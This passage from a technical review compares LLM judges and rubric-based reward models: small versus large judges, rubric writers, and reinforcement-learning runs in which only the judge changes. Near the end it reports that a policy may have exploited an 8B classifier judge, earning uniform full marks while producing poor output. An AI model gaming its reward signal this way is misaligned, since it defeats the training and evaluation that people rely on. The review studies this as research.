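*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of all three resources. It tests Qwen3 models of three sizes as judges and measures the computation each method required. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. Each rubric covered a type of task rather than a single prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers. The accuracy figures below are averages over the benchmark's four categories, and the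 last column gives the 4-billion-parameter judge's computation relative to the first row.

| What the judge had or did | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answers only | 51.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 53.8 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 56.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| General rubric | 52.9 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
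| Reasoning before the verdict | 62.0 | 77.9 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning was the best use of computation at every judge size, adding about 10 points. With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge came within about a point of the 4-billion-parameter judge without it. The smaller judge also used somewhat less computation, if computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Combining several quick verdicts used more computation than reasoning and added at most 2 points, which is consistent with the formula for repeated runs if the judge's errors are strongly correlated.

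Rubrics and reference answers, by contrast, helped the larger judges more. A reference answer added 6 points for the largest judge and 3 for the middle one, but made the smallest slightly worse. A rubric added about 5 points for the largest, 4 for the middle one and 1 for the smallest. Among models this small, better supervision and more parameters are complements, because a judge needs a certain capability before it can use the supervision. In RubricBench, the pattern was reversed, and human rubrics added 33 points over no rubric for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics help smaller judges most, but the smallest Qwen3 models are probably much weaker than the judges in those studies.

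The averages hide one category, safety, in which a rubric clearly made up for a judge's smaller size. The task there is to apply a policy. A rubric raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's score from 71.6% to 84.5%, slightly above the 84.2% that the 4-billion-parameter judge scored without one. The rubric also helped both judges more than reasoning did, and it brought the larger one to 95.3%. The safety rubrics described what a proper refusal looks like and when a refusal is unnecessary. Longer reasoning can't supply those rules if the judge hasn't learned the policy.

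In mathematics and code, however, a general rubric lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 63.4%, while reasoning raised it to 86.9%. A rule that the answer should be correct doesn't help the judge determine whether it is. The safety rubric also lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety, from 47.8% to 44.0%. On the hardest chat pairs, that judge's accuracy stayed below 50% whatever help it had. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity to be reliable.

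### Judges and physicians

Researchers can use HealthBench to test whether judges apply expert criteria as the experts would. Its validation set contains 29,511 answers that physicians graded against 34 general criteria, giving 60,896 grades in total, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Researchers usually measure agreement between judge and physicians with macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the two scores, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

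OpenAI's GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, has a macro F1 of 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians' agreement with each other ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic. It attributes the judge's score mainly to disagreement among the physicians, who differed on about 22.5% of cases. When two physicians disagree about a case, even a larger judge can't agree with both.

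The most useful comparison of judges comes from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently decided whether an answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The study then compared the resulting 997 verdicts with those of nine versions of the judge, six of which are listed in the table.

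| Judge | Macro F1 against the agreed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |

An open model with 27 billion parameters did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-6.1-Sol. All the judges scored above 0.756, the agreement between the two physicians, but this comparison favors the judges because they were scored against the agreed verdicts, which are less noisy than one physician's. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the agreed verdicts, but these scores are inflated because their own opinions went into those verdicts. The best judges are probably about as reliable as a single physician at this task.

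Reasoning made the 27-billion-parameter judge slightly worse here, although it was the best method for the small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench. Checking whether an answer states a particular fact takes little reasoning. Every judge was stricter than the physicians, and the versions of Qwen3.8 that reasoned were even stricter, so they may have found reasons to reject statements a physician would accept.

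Differences in judges' strictness change the scores more than the rankings. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, used three judges with 32, 70 and 120 billion parameters to apply HealthBench's criteria. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave the highest scores and the 120-billion-parameter judge the lowest, but all three ranked the MedPsy models in the same order. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge's strictness harms training only when it varies from one answer to another.

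More capable judges may not correct the errors that remain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to three inexpensive language models, more expensive models from the same families, and two "decision models". Decision models return probabilities for the permitted verdicts without writing any text. On a set of HealthBench answers, the inexpensive models agreed with physicians on 70.4% to 79.6% of verdicts, and the two decision models on 75.4% and 77.1%.

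The judges made many of the same mistakes. When a decision model was confidently wrong, the inexpensive language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. The more expensive models repeated those errors too. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge improved accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible threshold for passing them on.

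On criteria with several levels, most of the judges also gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that aren't written in the criteria. If so, the judges lack information about how people use the scale, which a developer could supply more easily with a few sentences or some graded examples than with extra parameters.

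## Small models trained to write and apply rubrics

On RubricBench, the judges score more than 20 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they write themselves, but few developers can pay people to write one for every prompt. Researchers have instead trained small models, mostly with 8 billion parameters, to write better rubrics and apply them more reliably. Several teams report that their small models match or beat a much larger one.

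Such a result can have two explanations. The small model may have learned from human preference labels something that a larger model would have known or worked out, in which case human supervision has replaced parameters. Or it may have learned from rubrics, verdicts or labels that a larger model wrote, which is called distillation. The result then still depends on the larger model's parameters, and a developer training the strongest model available may have no stronger one to distill from.

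### Good and bad rubrics in C2

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, began by measuring how much a rubric can help or harm a small judge. They used the hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. They trained Qwen3-8B and a weaker open model, Tulu3-8B, to reason about two answers and pick the better one, then had the original models write rubrics. Most of these rubrics hardly changed the judge's confidence.

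GPT-5 then graded five rubrics for each pair on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad rubric (1 or 2).

| Rubric | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Chosen at random | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| Good | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| Bad | 49.3 | 39.6 |

Bad rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy almost as much as good ones raised it. But the gain from good rubrics may partly reflect GPT-5's own judgment of the answers. GPT-5 saw both answers while grading the rubrics and was instructed to mark down those that favoured the worse one, so the rubrics it graded highly would tend to favour the answer it judged better.

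C2 replaces GPT-5's grades with a measurement. For each labelled pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, then judges the pair without a rubric and again with each of them. The measurement is the margin

$$m = \log P(\text{correct verdict}) - \log P(\text{wrong verdict}),$$

where the preference label determines which verdict is correct. If the margin is $m_0$ without a rubric and $m(r)$ with rubric $r$, the rubric counts as helpful when $m(r) > \max(0, m_0)$ and as misleading when $m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$.

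Suppose the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 60% without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% is helpful, with a margin of 1.39, and one that lowers it to 45% is misleading, with a margin of −0.20. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still gets the pair right. These labels describe a rubric's effect on one judge, so a sensible rubric can count as misleading if that judge misapplies it.

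Kawabata and Sugawara kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. They trained the rubric writer on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely than rejected text without a separate reward model. They trained the judge with GRPO on pairs with a helpful rubric, a misleading one or none. When there is a rubric, the judge must call it helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. It gains or loses 0.6 for its choice of answer, 0.3 for its assessment of the rubric and 0.1 for the format. If the format is correct, a correct choice after a wrong assessment therefore earns 0.4, and a wrong choice after a correct assessment earns −0.2.

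If the trained judge calls a new rubric misleading, C2 discards the verdict and has the judge compare the answers again without a rubric. When the researchers raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. C2 also made Tulu3-8B more robust, but when 90% of the rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than an ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics.

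### How far C2 matches a larger model

The main claim is that C2 lets an 8-billion-parameter reward model do as well as it would with rubrics from a model four times its size. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. The "ordinary judge" was trained on 5,000 preference labels but not with rubrics.

| Judge and rubrics | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no rubric | 75.0 | 45.3 |
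| Ordinary judge, no rubric | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| Ordinary judge, its base model's rubrics | 75.6 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 78.5 | 58.3 |

The claim holds for one of the two base models, Qwen3-8B. With that model, C2 and rubrics from Qwen3-32B gave equal average scores, though C2 was 3.2 points ahead on RM-Bench and 2.9 behind on RewardBench 2. With Tulu3-8B, C2 closed only about a fifth of the gap between using no rubric and using one from Qwen3-32B.

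The comparison also favours C2, because its judge had practised using rubrics and the ordinary judge had not. In another experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the trained writer's rubrics to the ordinary judge, which makes it possible to separate the writer's effect from the judge's. They published results for three of the benchmarks.

| Who wrote the ordinary judge's rubrics | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
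|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 80.5 | 58.6 |
| C2's trained writer | 81.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | 74.1 |

For both base models, training the writer closed only about a quarter of the gap to Qwen3-32B's rubrics. The complete C2 system scored 83.5 with Qwen3-8B, so most of its improvement came from the judge. Training without misleading rubrics lowered that score to 80.7, the largest drop from any change the researchers tried.

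C2 generates about 2.4 times as much text per comparison as a judge without rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara matched the computation by giving the ordinary judge extra votes, C2 still led by about 2 points. C2 also helped in training a policy. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, was 40.9% after DPO on pairs chosen by C2 and 38.2% after DPO on pairs chosen by the ordinary judge.

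### Rubrics that give away the answer

C2's writer is given both answers before it writes a rubric, as was Qwen3-32B in the comparison. A larger model that can identify the right answer may therefore put its verdict into the rubric. In one published example, the problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. The two answers are 72 and 120. C2's writer produced a criterion that checks whether the answer identifies 72 or gives an incorrect sum such as 120. In another example, a rubric from the untrained Tulu3-8B includes the remark that Assistant A's answer is more accurate.

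A judge with such a rubric only has to match a number or a name. This could explain why Qwen3-32B's rubrics helped Tulu3-8B much more than Qwen3-8B, which can probably solve many of the problems itself. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the rubrics raised Tulu3-8B's accuracy from 35.8% to 59.2%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 60.1% to 63.9%. Kawabata and Sugawara don't report Qwen3-32B's own accuracy as a judge, so we can't tell how close the rubrics brought the smaller models to it.

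C2's training may even encourage rubrics that reveal the answer, because few other rubrics would shift the judge's margin as much. Training also improved the rubrics in more ordinary ways. The researchers inspected 80 rubrics from before training and 80 from after, without knowing which were which. The share with no faults rose from 35% to 52.5%, and the share with only vague criteria fell from 34% to 5%. But the share with requirements beyond those in the prompt rose from 12.5% to 19%.

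Showing the writer both answers also increases the number of rubrics needed. A rubric written from the prompt alone works for every answer, whereas C2 needs a new one for each pair. Comparing every pair among 16 answers to a prompt would take 120 rubrics instead of one.

### Learning from a larger model's rubrics and verdicts

*OpenRubrics* avoids that cost with a rubric writer that sees only the prompt. Its writer and judge, together called Rubric-RM, learned from two proprietary models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training rubrics after seeing which answer was preferred, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote the verdicts. The training rubrics could contain only the prompt's explicit requirements and general principles that mentioned no names, facts or topics. They therefore couldn't give away the answer to a question, and the small judge could learn the larger models' subject knowledge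 only from the verdicts.

The table gives average accuracy on ten tests. RM-R1 is a family of judges that reason before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training, using its own rubrics | 57.7 |
| Best rival with 7 billion parameters | 61.7 |
| Rubric-RM, 4B | 68.4 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 70.1 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B, majority of five verdicts | 73.0 |
| RM-R1, 14B, two versions | 69.9 and 71.7 |
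| GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's verdicts | 71.3 |

Even the 4-billion-parameter version beat every rival with 7 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as rivals with 14 billion. Each version runs two models of the stated size but was still more than twice as fast as the 14-billion-parameter judges, which write much longer explanations. The improvement seems to have come from distillation, since training took Qwen3-8B from 57.7 to within about a point of its two teachers' combined score (last row).

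Rubric-RM did better than RM-R1 on instruction following. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 34.4% on a test of precise instructions, while a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 23.8%. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the same RM-R1 scored higher, with 74.8% to Rubric-RM's 67.0%. A rubric that lists the prompt's explicit requirements is most useful when one of the answers breaks them.

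In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B, and changed how it wrote rubrics. The teacher first examined each of the two answers separately, quoting passages to support its remarks, then wrote a short rubric based on the differences between the two sets of remarks. The researchers kept only rubrics that led the teacher to choose the preferred answer, and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples to write similar ones.

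With the resulting rubrics, an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge improved its average on three benchmarks from 76.4 to 85.8 without further training. When the rubric writer had learned from rubrics that the teacher wrote in a single step, the average rose only to 79.0. A 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 83.5, and INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, scored 81.4. Training the judge on 3,000 of the teacher's verdicts with explanations raised its average to 87.0.

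As with Skywork-Reward-V2, much of the small model's advantage over INF-ORM came from being less affected by attractive style. The fully trained CDRRM scored 81.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 44.8% for INF-ORM. On the original RewardBench, however, INF-ORM scored higher, with 95.1% to CDRRM's 92.0%.

More training examples hardly helped. The untrained judge averaged 85.6 with a rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0 with one trained on 12,000. Training the judge on more than 3,000 examples also brought little improvement, in tests of up to 20,000. Liu and colleagues present this as data efficiency, and 3,000 is tiny next to the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. But each example included a 235-billion-parameter model's analysis of both answers, so the number of examples greatly understates the supervision. One would also expect the early plateau if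 the small model mainly needed to learn how the larger model compares answers.

CDRRM's rubric writer, like C2's, sees both answers. When a user asked for an executive summary of a website, one answer broke off mid-sentence, and the writer included a criterion against this. A writer that saw only the prompt would be unlikely to include this criterion, which leaves the judge little to decide. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the untrained judge reached 86.5% accuracy with CDRRM's rubrics, compared with 73.0% for Rubric-RM. Both systems use Qwen3-8B and the same source of preference data. The difference probably comes from CDRRM's larger teacher, its method of comparison and its access to both answers, but no experiment separates the effects of these factors.

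Liu and colleagues also tested whether long rubrics improve accuracy. Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data have at least seven criteria. Deleting up to three criteria at random and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

### Training the writer and the judge together

A model that only imitates its teachers' rubrics and verdicts has little opportunity to learn where the teachers were wrong. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds reinforcement learning on the preference labels. Its system, Rubric-ARM, starts by imitating synthetic rubrics and verdicts, as Rubric-RM does. GRPO then trains the judge and the rubric writer in alternation, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The judge is rewarded for agreeing with the label and for addressing every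 criterion. The writer, which sees only the prompt, receives 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The judge trains first because the writer's reward is noisier. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and let $u(r)$ be the change in the writer's parameters that would make that rubric likelier. The variance of one update to the writer is

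$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left[p(r)\,u(r)\right].$$

The expectation term reflects the judge's inconsistency and shrinks as the judge becomes reliable. The variance term reflects differences between the rubrics that the writer tries, and training the judge on a fixed rubric avoids this noise. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates are noisier overall than the judge's, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates.

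Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on the ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. The order made little difference to average accuracy on the other nine.

Rubric-ARM scored 74.8, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM, which has the same base model. It also scored slightly higher than three judges with 32 billion parameters, which got between 73.3 and 74.0. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model than the Flash-Lite version that taught Rubric-RM, scored 78.5. Rubric-ARM beat the combination of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by 3.5 points. Imitating those two models is unlikely to explain this lead, so it is good evidence that the labels contributed to it. The rubrics also became shorter, and scoring 100 prompts took 34 seconds, compared with 105 for Rubric-RM.

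The improvement didn't carry over to every benchmark. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested Rubric-ARM on RubricBench, where Rubric-ARM got 48.6% of pairs right, slightly worse than guessing. Its rubrics also lowered the accuracy of a much larger judge, OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-120B, from 55.2% without a rubric to 52.0%. On the safety pairs, the judge's accuracy fell from 60% to 25%. Rubric-ARM was trained mostly on general chat and instruction following, so its rubric writer was probably trained on few requests that a model should refuse.

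### Learning how much each criterion should count

*Support Vector Rubrics* proposes SVR, a system that selects criteria for each prompt from a shared bank instead of writing a new rubric. To build the bank, GPT-OSS-120B takes about 37,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and proposes criteria that the preferred answer in each pair meets better than the other one does. SVR collects these into a bank of 1,024 criteria, and a small neural network learns to select from them using the words in a prompt.

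To compare answers A and B, GPT-OSS-120B gives a verdict $z_i$ on each selected criterion. If only A meets the criterion and A is also better on that point, $z_i$ is 1.25. If both meet it but B is better, $z_i$ is −0.25. SVR combines the verdicts into

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i,$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the criterion's relevance to prompt $x$ and $w_i$ is a weight that applies to all prompts. A positive $F$ favours A. When A is the preferred answer, the main part of the training loss is $\log(1+e^{-F})$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss used for scalar reward models. SVR therefore resembles a scalar reward model that uses a judge's verdicts as input in place of a language model's internal state.

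Training takes three rounds. Between rounds, SVR finds the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes a plausible but inferior answer, then proposes criteria that would expose the answer's fault.

The table compares the results on RubricBench with average accuracy on three general benchmarks: both versions of RewardBench, and RM-Bench.

| Reward model | General benchmarks | RubricBench |
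|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8B | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, its own rubrics | 78.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SVR | 87.2 | 82.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 68.1 | 48.6 |

On RubricBench, SVR came within 0.3 points of the 83.1% that the same judge scored with human rubrics. But SVR and the human rubrics often failed on different pairs. Both led to the right verdict on 69.6% of pairs, close to the 68.8% expected if their errors were unrelated. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. SVR favoured a list of suggested improvements over an answer that supplied one, because it had no criterion for whether an answer performs the task.

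Most of the improvement came from the weights. With equal weights on the six selected criteria, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about 5 points above self-written rubrics. *From Structure to Validity* found that weighting hardly mattered, but this may not hold for weights learned from tens of thousands of labels.

Using only the highest-weighted criterion for each prompt gave 81.5%, which is surprisingly high for a single reusable rule. Because many of RubricBench's worse answers are long or heavily formatted, a general rule about following the request would often pick the right answer. SVR also chose specialist criteria about code or science in only 34 of roughly 45,700 selections, although about half of the prompts concern coding, science or mathematics.

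On the general benchmarks, SVR improved on the judge alone by only 0.2 points, and a scalar model with 8 billion parameters beat both. The scalar model's lead was largest on safety, at 96.7% to 72.4% on the second version of RewardBench, but SVR led on precise instructions, at 81.9% to 64.1%. For general use, training on 26 million preference pairs made up for the scalar model's far smaller size, and a rubric improved the larger judge only on some tasks.

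The finished bank also helps judges that weren't used to build it. GPT-OSS-20B scored 77.4% on RubricBench with the bank and 55.3% without it. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 63.7% without the bank, so good criteria made up for a twentyfold difference in size on these pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B, but with the bank it scored 5 points higher, so its extra parameters helped only when it had good criteria.

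### Who supplied the preferences

Four of the five systems used a larger model's rubrics, criteria or verdicts. The source of the preference labels also needs checking, because many didn't come from people.

| System | Source of the preference labels | Source of the rubrics used in training |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Language models | The 8-billion-parameter base model |
| Rubric-RM | People, language models, reward models and programs | GPT-4.1-mini |
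| CDRRM | Mostly the same mixture as Rubric-RM | Qwen3-235B |
| Rubric-ARM | The general part of Rubric-RM's mixture | Synthetic rubrics at first, then its own |
| SVR | People | GPT-OSS-120B |

C2 took its labels from UltraFeedback, and *OpenRubrics* combined UltraFeedback with several other sources. For science and medicine, two scalar reward models ranked the answers, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. For instructions that a program can check, the preferred answer was one that passed the check.

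C2 comes closest to showing that preference labels can substitute for model size, because no larger model wrote its rubrics or verdicts. But its labels came from language models, so some of what it learned may be distillation. SVR's supervision most clearly comes from humans, but it relied on a 120-billion-parameter model to propose the criteria and apply them during training. SVR used the human labels to learn which of that model's verdicts were reliable, so the labels supplemented the large model's ability but didn't replace it.

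A cleaner test would combine the two designs by training C2 on HelpSteer3's human labels, starting from base models of several sizes. The rubric writer would also have to see only the prompt, so that it couldn't reveal the answer. If an 8-billion-parameter system then matched a 32-billion-parameter one without this training, training on human preferences would have made up for having 24 billion fewer parameters in both the writer and the judge.

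## Reinforcement-learning runs in which only the judge changes

A small judge that matches a larger one when grading fixed answers may still train a worse policy. To test this, researchers run training several times from the same starting policy, with the same prompts and rubrics, and change only the judge. A separate evaluator then grades the resulting policies. Because each judge requires a full training run, most studies train with each one only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

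### Medical rubrics with judges of different sizes

Gunjal and colleagues first tested judges on fixed answers. They took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts with clinician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of several sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Rubrics helped judges of every size score the approved answer above the worse one, and helped the smaller judges most. Scale AI, the company behind the study, concludes that a rubric lets a small judge rival a much larger one.

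This test may overstate how much rubrics help, because the models that wrote them usually had a reference answer to work from. That was probably the clinicians' approved answer, in which case each rubric partly described the answer the judge was supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference answer still helped, but less.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different judges. The table gives each policy's score in percent.

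| Judge during training | With rubrics | Without rubrics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |

The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge was the worst by about 3 points without rubrics, but adding rubrics made it better than either policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge. At face value, the rubrics made up for a difference of at least 25 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter judge, however, gained almost nothing from rubrics, and its policy was the worst of the four trained with them. Chance may explain much of this, since two runs elsewhere in the study that appear to share the same set-up scored 35.9 and 37.2. Only the smallest judge's gain is clearly larger than that 1.3-point difference.

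Gunjal and colleagues also kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge and changed its input. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a judge | 20.4 |
| Judge sees only the prompt and the answer | 23.9 |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge sees a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
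| Judge sees a physician's rubric | 34.8 |
| Judge sees a model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric added 8 to 12 points, far more than any change of judge in the first table. Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, even though the physicians' should have had an advantage because HealthBench also grades the final answers against criteria that physicians wrote. On RubricBench, human rubrics were far better than generated ones, but the models there wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone.

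The size of the rubric writer also mattered less than the information it had. When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9 with a 7-billion-parameter writer, 32.7 with a 72-billion-parameter writer and 34.2 with GPT-4o. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised the policy's score from 32.4 to 35.9. A fixed list of general criteria, such as factual accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

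### Reading a verdict from inside a small model

The most direct test of judge size comes from Xie and colleagues in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They suspected that small models know more about an answer than their written verdicts reveal. As a language model reads a text, it builds up a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to choose its next word. The researchers gave Qwen3 models a prompt, an answer and one criterion. They took the hidden state $h$ at the end of the text and trained a linear classifier to predict whether GPT-4o thought the answer met the criterion:

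$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model frozen. The reward for an answer is the average of $p$ over the criteria, weighted by their importance. The result resembles a scalar reward model that scores an answer on one criterion at a time.

The table shows agreement with GPT-4o, measured by macro F1, on 300 held-out science questions with two answers to each.

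| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Even the smallest model's classifier beat the largest model's written verdicts. The small models were too lenient when writing verdicts. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model accepted an answer that stated only that stars fuse hydrogen into helium, when the criterion required an explanation that nuclear fusion releases energy by converting mass. Such mistakes made up 34% of that model's written verdicts but only 7% of its classifier's.

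The written verdicts are a weak baseline, though, because the prompt told the judges to reply with only a 0 or 1. Jayarao and colleagues found that small Qwen3 judges improve by about 10 points when they reason first.

With labels for only 50 questions, or about 750 criteria, the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier reached 0.767, slightly above the best result from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. After that, the gain per added label fell quickly. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions added 0.029, as did going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. At those rates, doubling the labels adds as much as multiplying the parameters by about 1.6, close to the factor of 1.5 from Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

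### The larger classifiers trained worse policies

For the reinforcement-learning runs, Xie and colleagues trained new classifiers on 500 answers, using 3,766 criterion labels that GPT-4o supplied for about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded each finished policy's answers to 100 new prompts. The agreement figures below come from the earlier test, which used classifiers trained on more labels.

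| Judge during training | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

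The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate one trained the second best. The intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, and one run per judge can't show how much results would vary between runs. The gap between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter classifiers is large enough to take seriously, but the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier's lead over the written verdicts is not.

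Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the larger classifiers giving nearly every answer full marks. They examined eight groups of four answers from the end of three of the runs.

| Judge | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B classifier | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B classifier | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

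A policy learns very little from scores this uniform, as Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance predicts. GRPO may even worsen the problem, because it enlarges differences of 0.0005 until they affect training as much as real ones, and the policy may then fit noise.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the rewards come from the end of training. A policy that had learned to exploit the 8-billion-parameter classifier would also get full marks, so the uniform scores could be a result of over-optimisation rather than its cause. GPT-4o gave that policy only 0.506 on the test prompts, and it gave zero to one answer that repeated fragments of chat formatting. A larger model also has a longer hidden state, so its classifier has more weights to fit to the same 3,766 labels and may become overconfident. Measuring the spread of rewards at the start of training would help distinguish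 these explanations.

The classifiers may also have scored answers unlike those they were trained on. When the researchers added answers from two other model families to the fixed test, the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier's agreement fell from 0.835 to 0.741, even though no policy was being trained to raise its score in that test.

The small classifier and the 8-billion-parameter judge, which gave written verdicts, differed in training as well as size. GPT-4o supplied the classifier's labels and also graded the final policies, so the classifier had learned the evaluator's standards, while the larger judge had received no labels. A fairer comparison would train the larger judge to write verdicts using the same labels before using it as the reward. On the fixed test, similar training raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708.

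In a blind comparison run to check the evaluator, people preferred the policy trained with the small classifier on 72 of 100 prompts and the starting policy on 6. The trained policy also answered 38.8% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 33.5% for the starting policy. These results show that training worked, but they don't compare the classifier with the larger judge.

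The saving in computation is more certain. The larger judge has 4.7 times as many parameters as the small classifier but used 10.7 times as much judge time, 25 hours compared with 2.3, because the classifier doesn't generate text. Using the classifier shortened the whole run by only about a fifth, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, since generating the policy's answers and training on them still took time.

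### Rubrics that adapt to the judge

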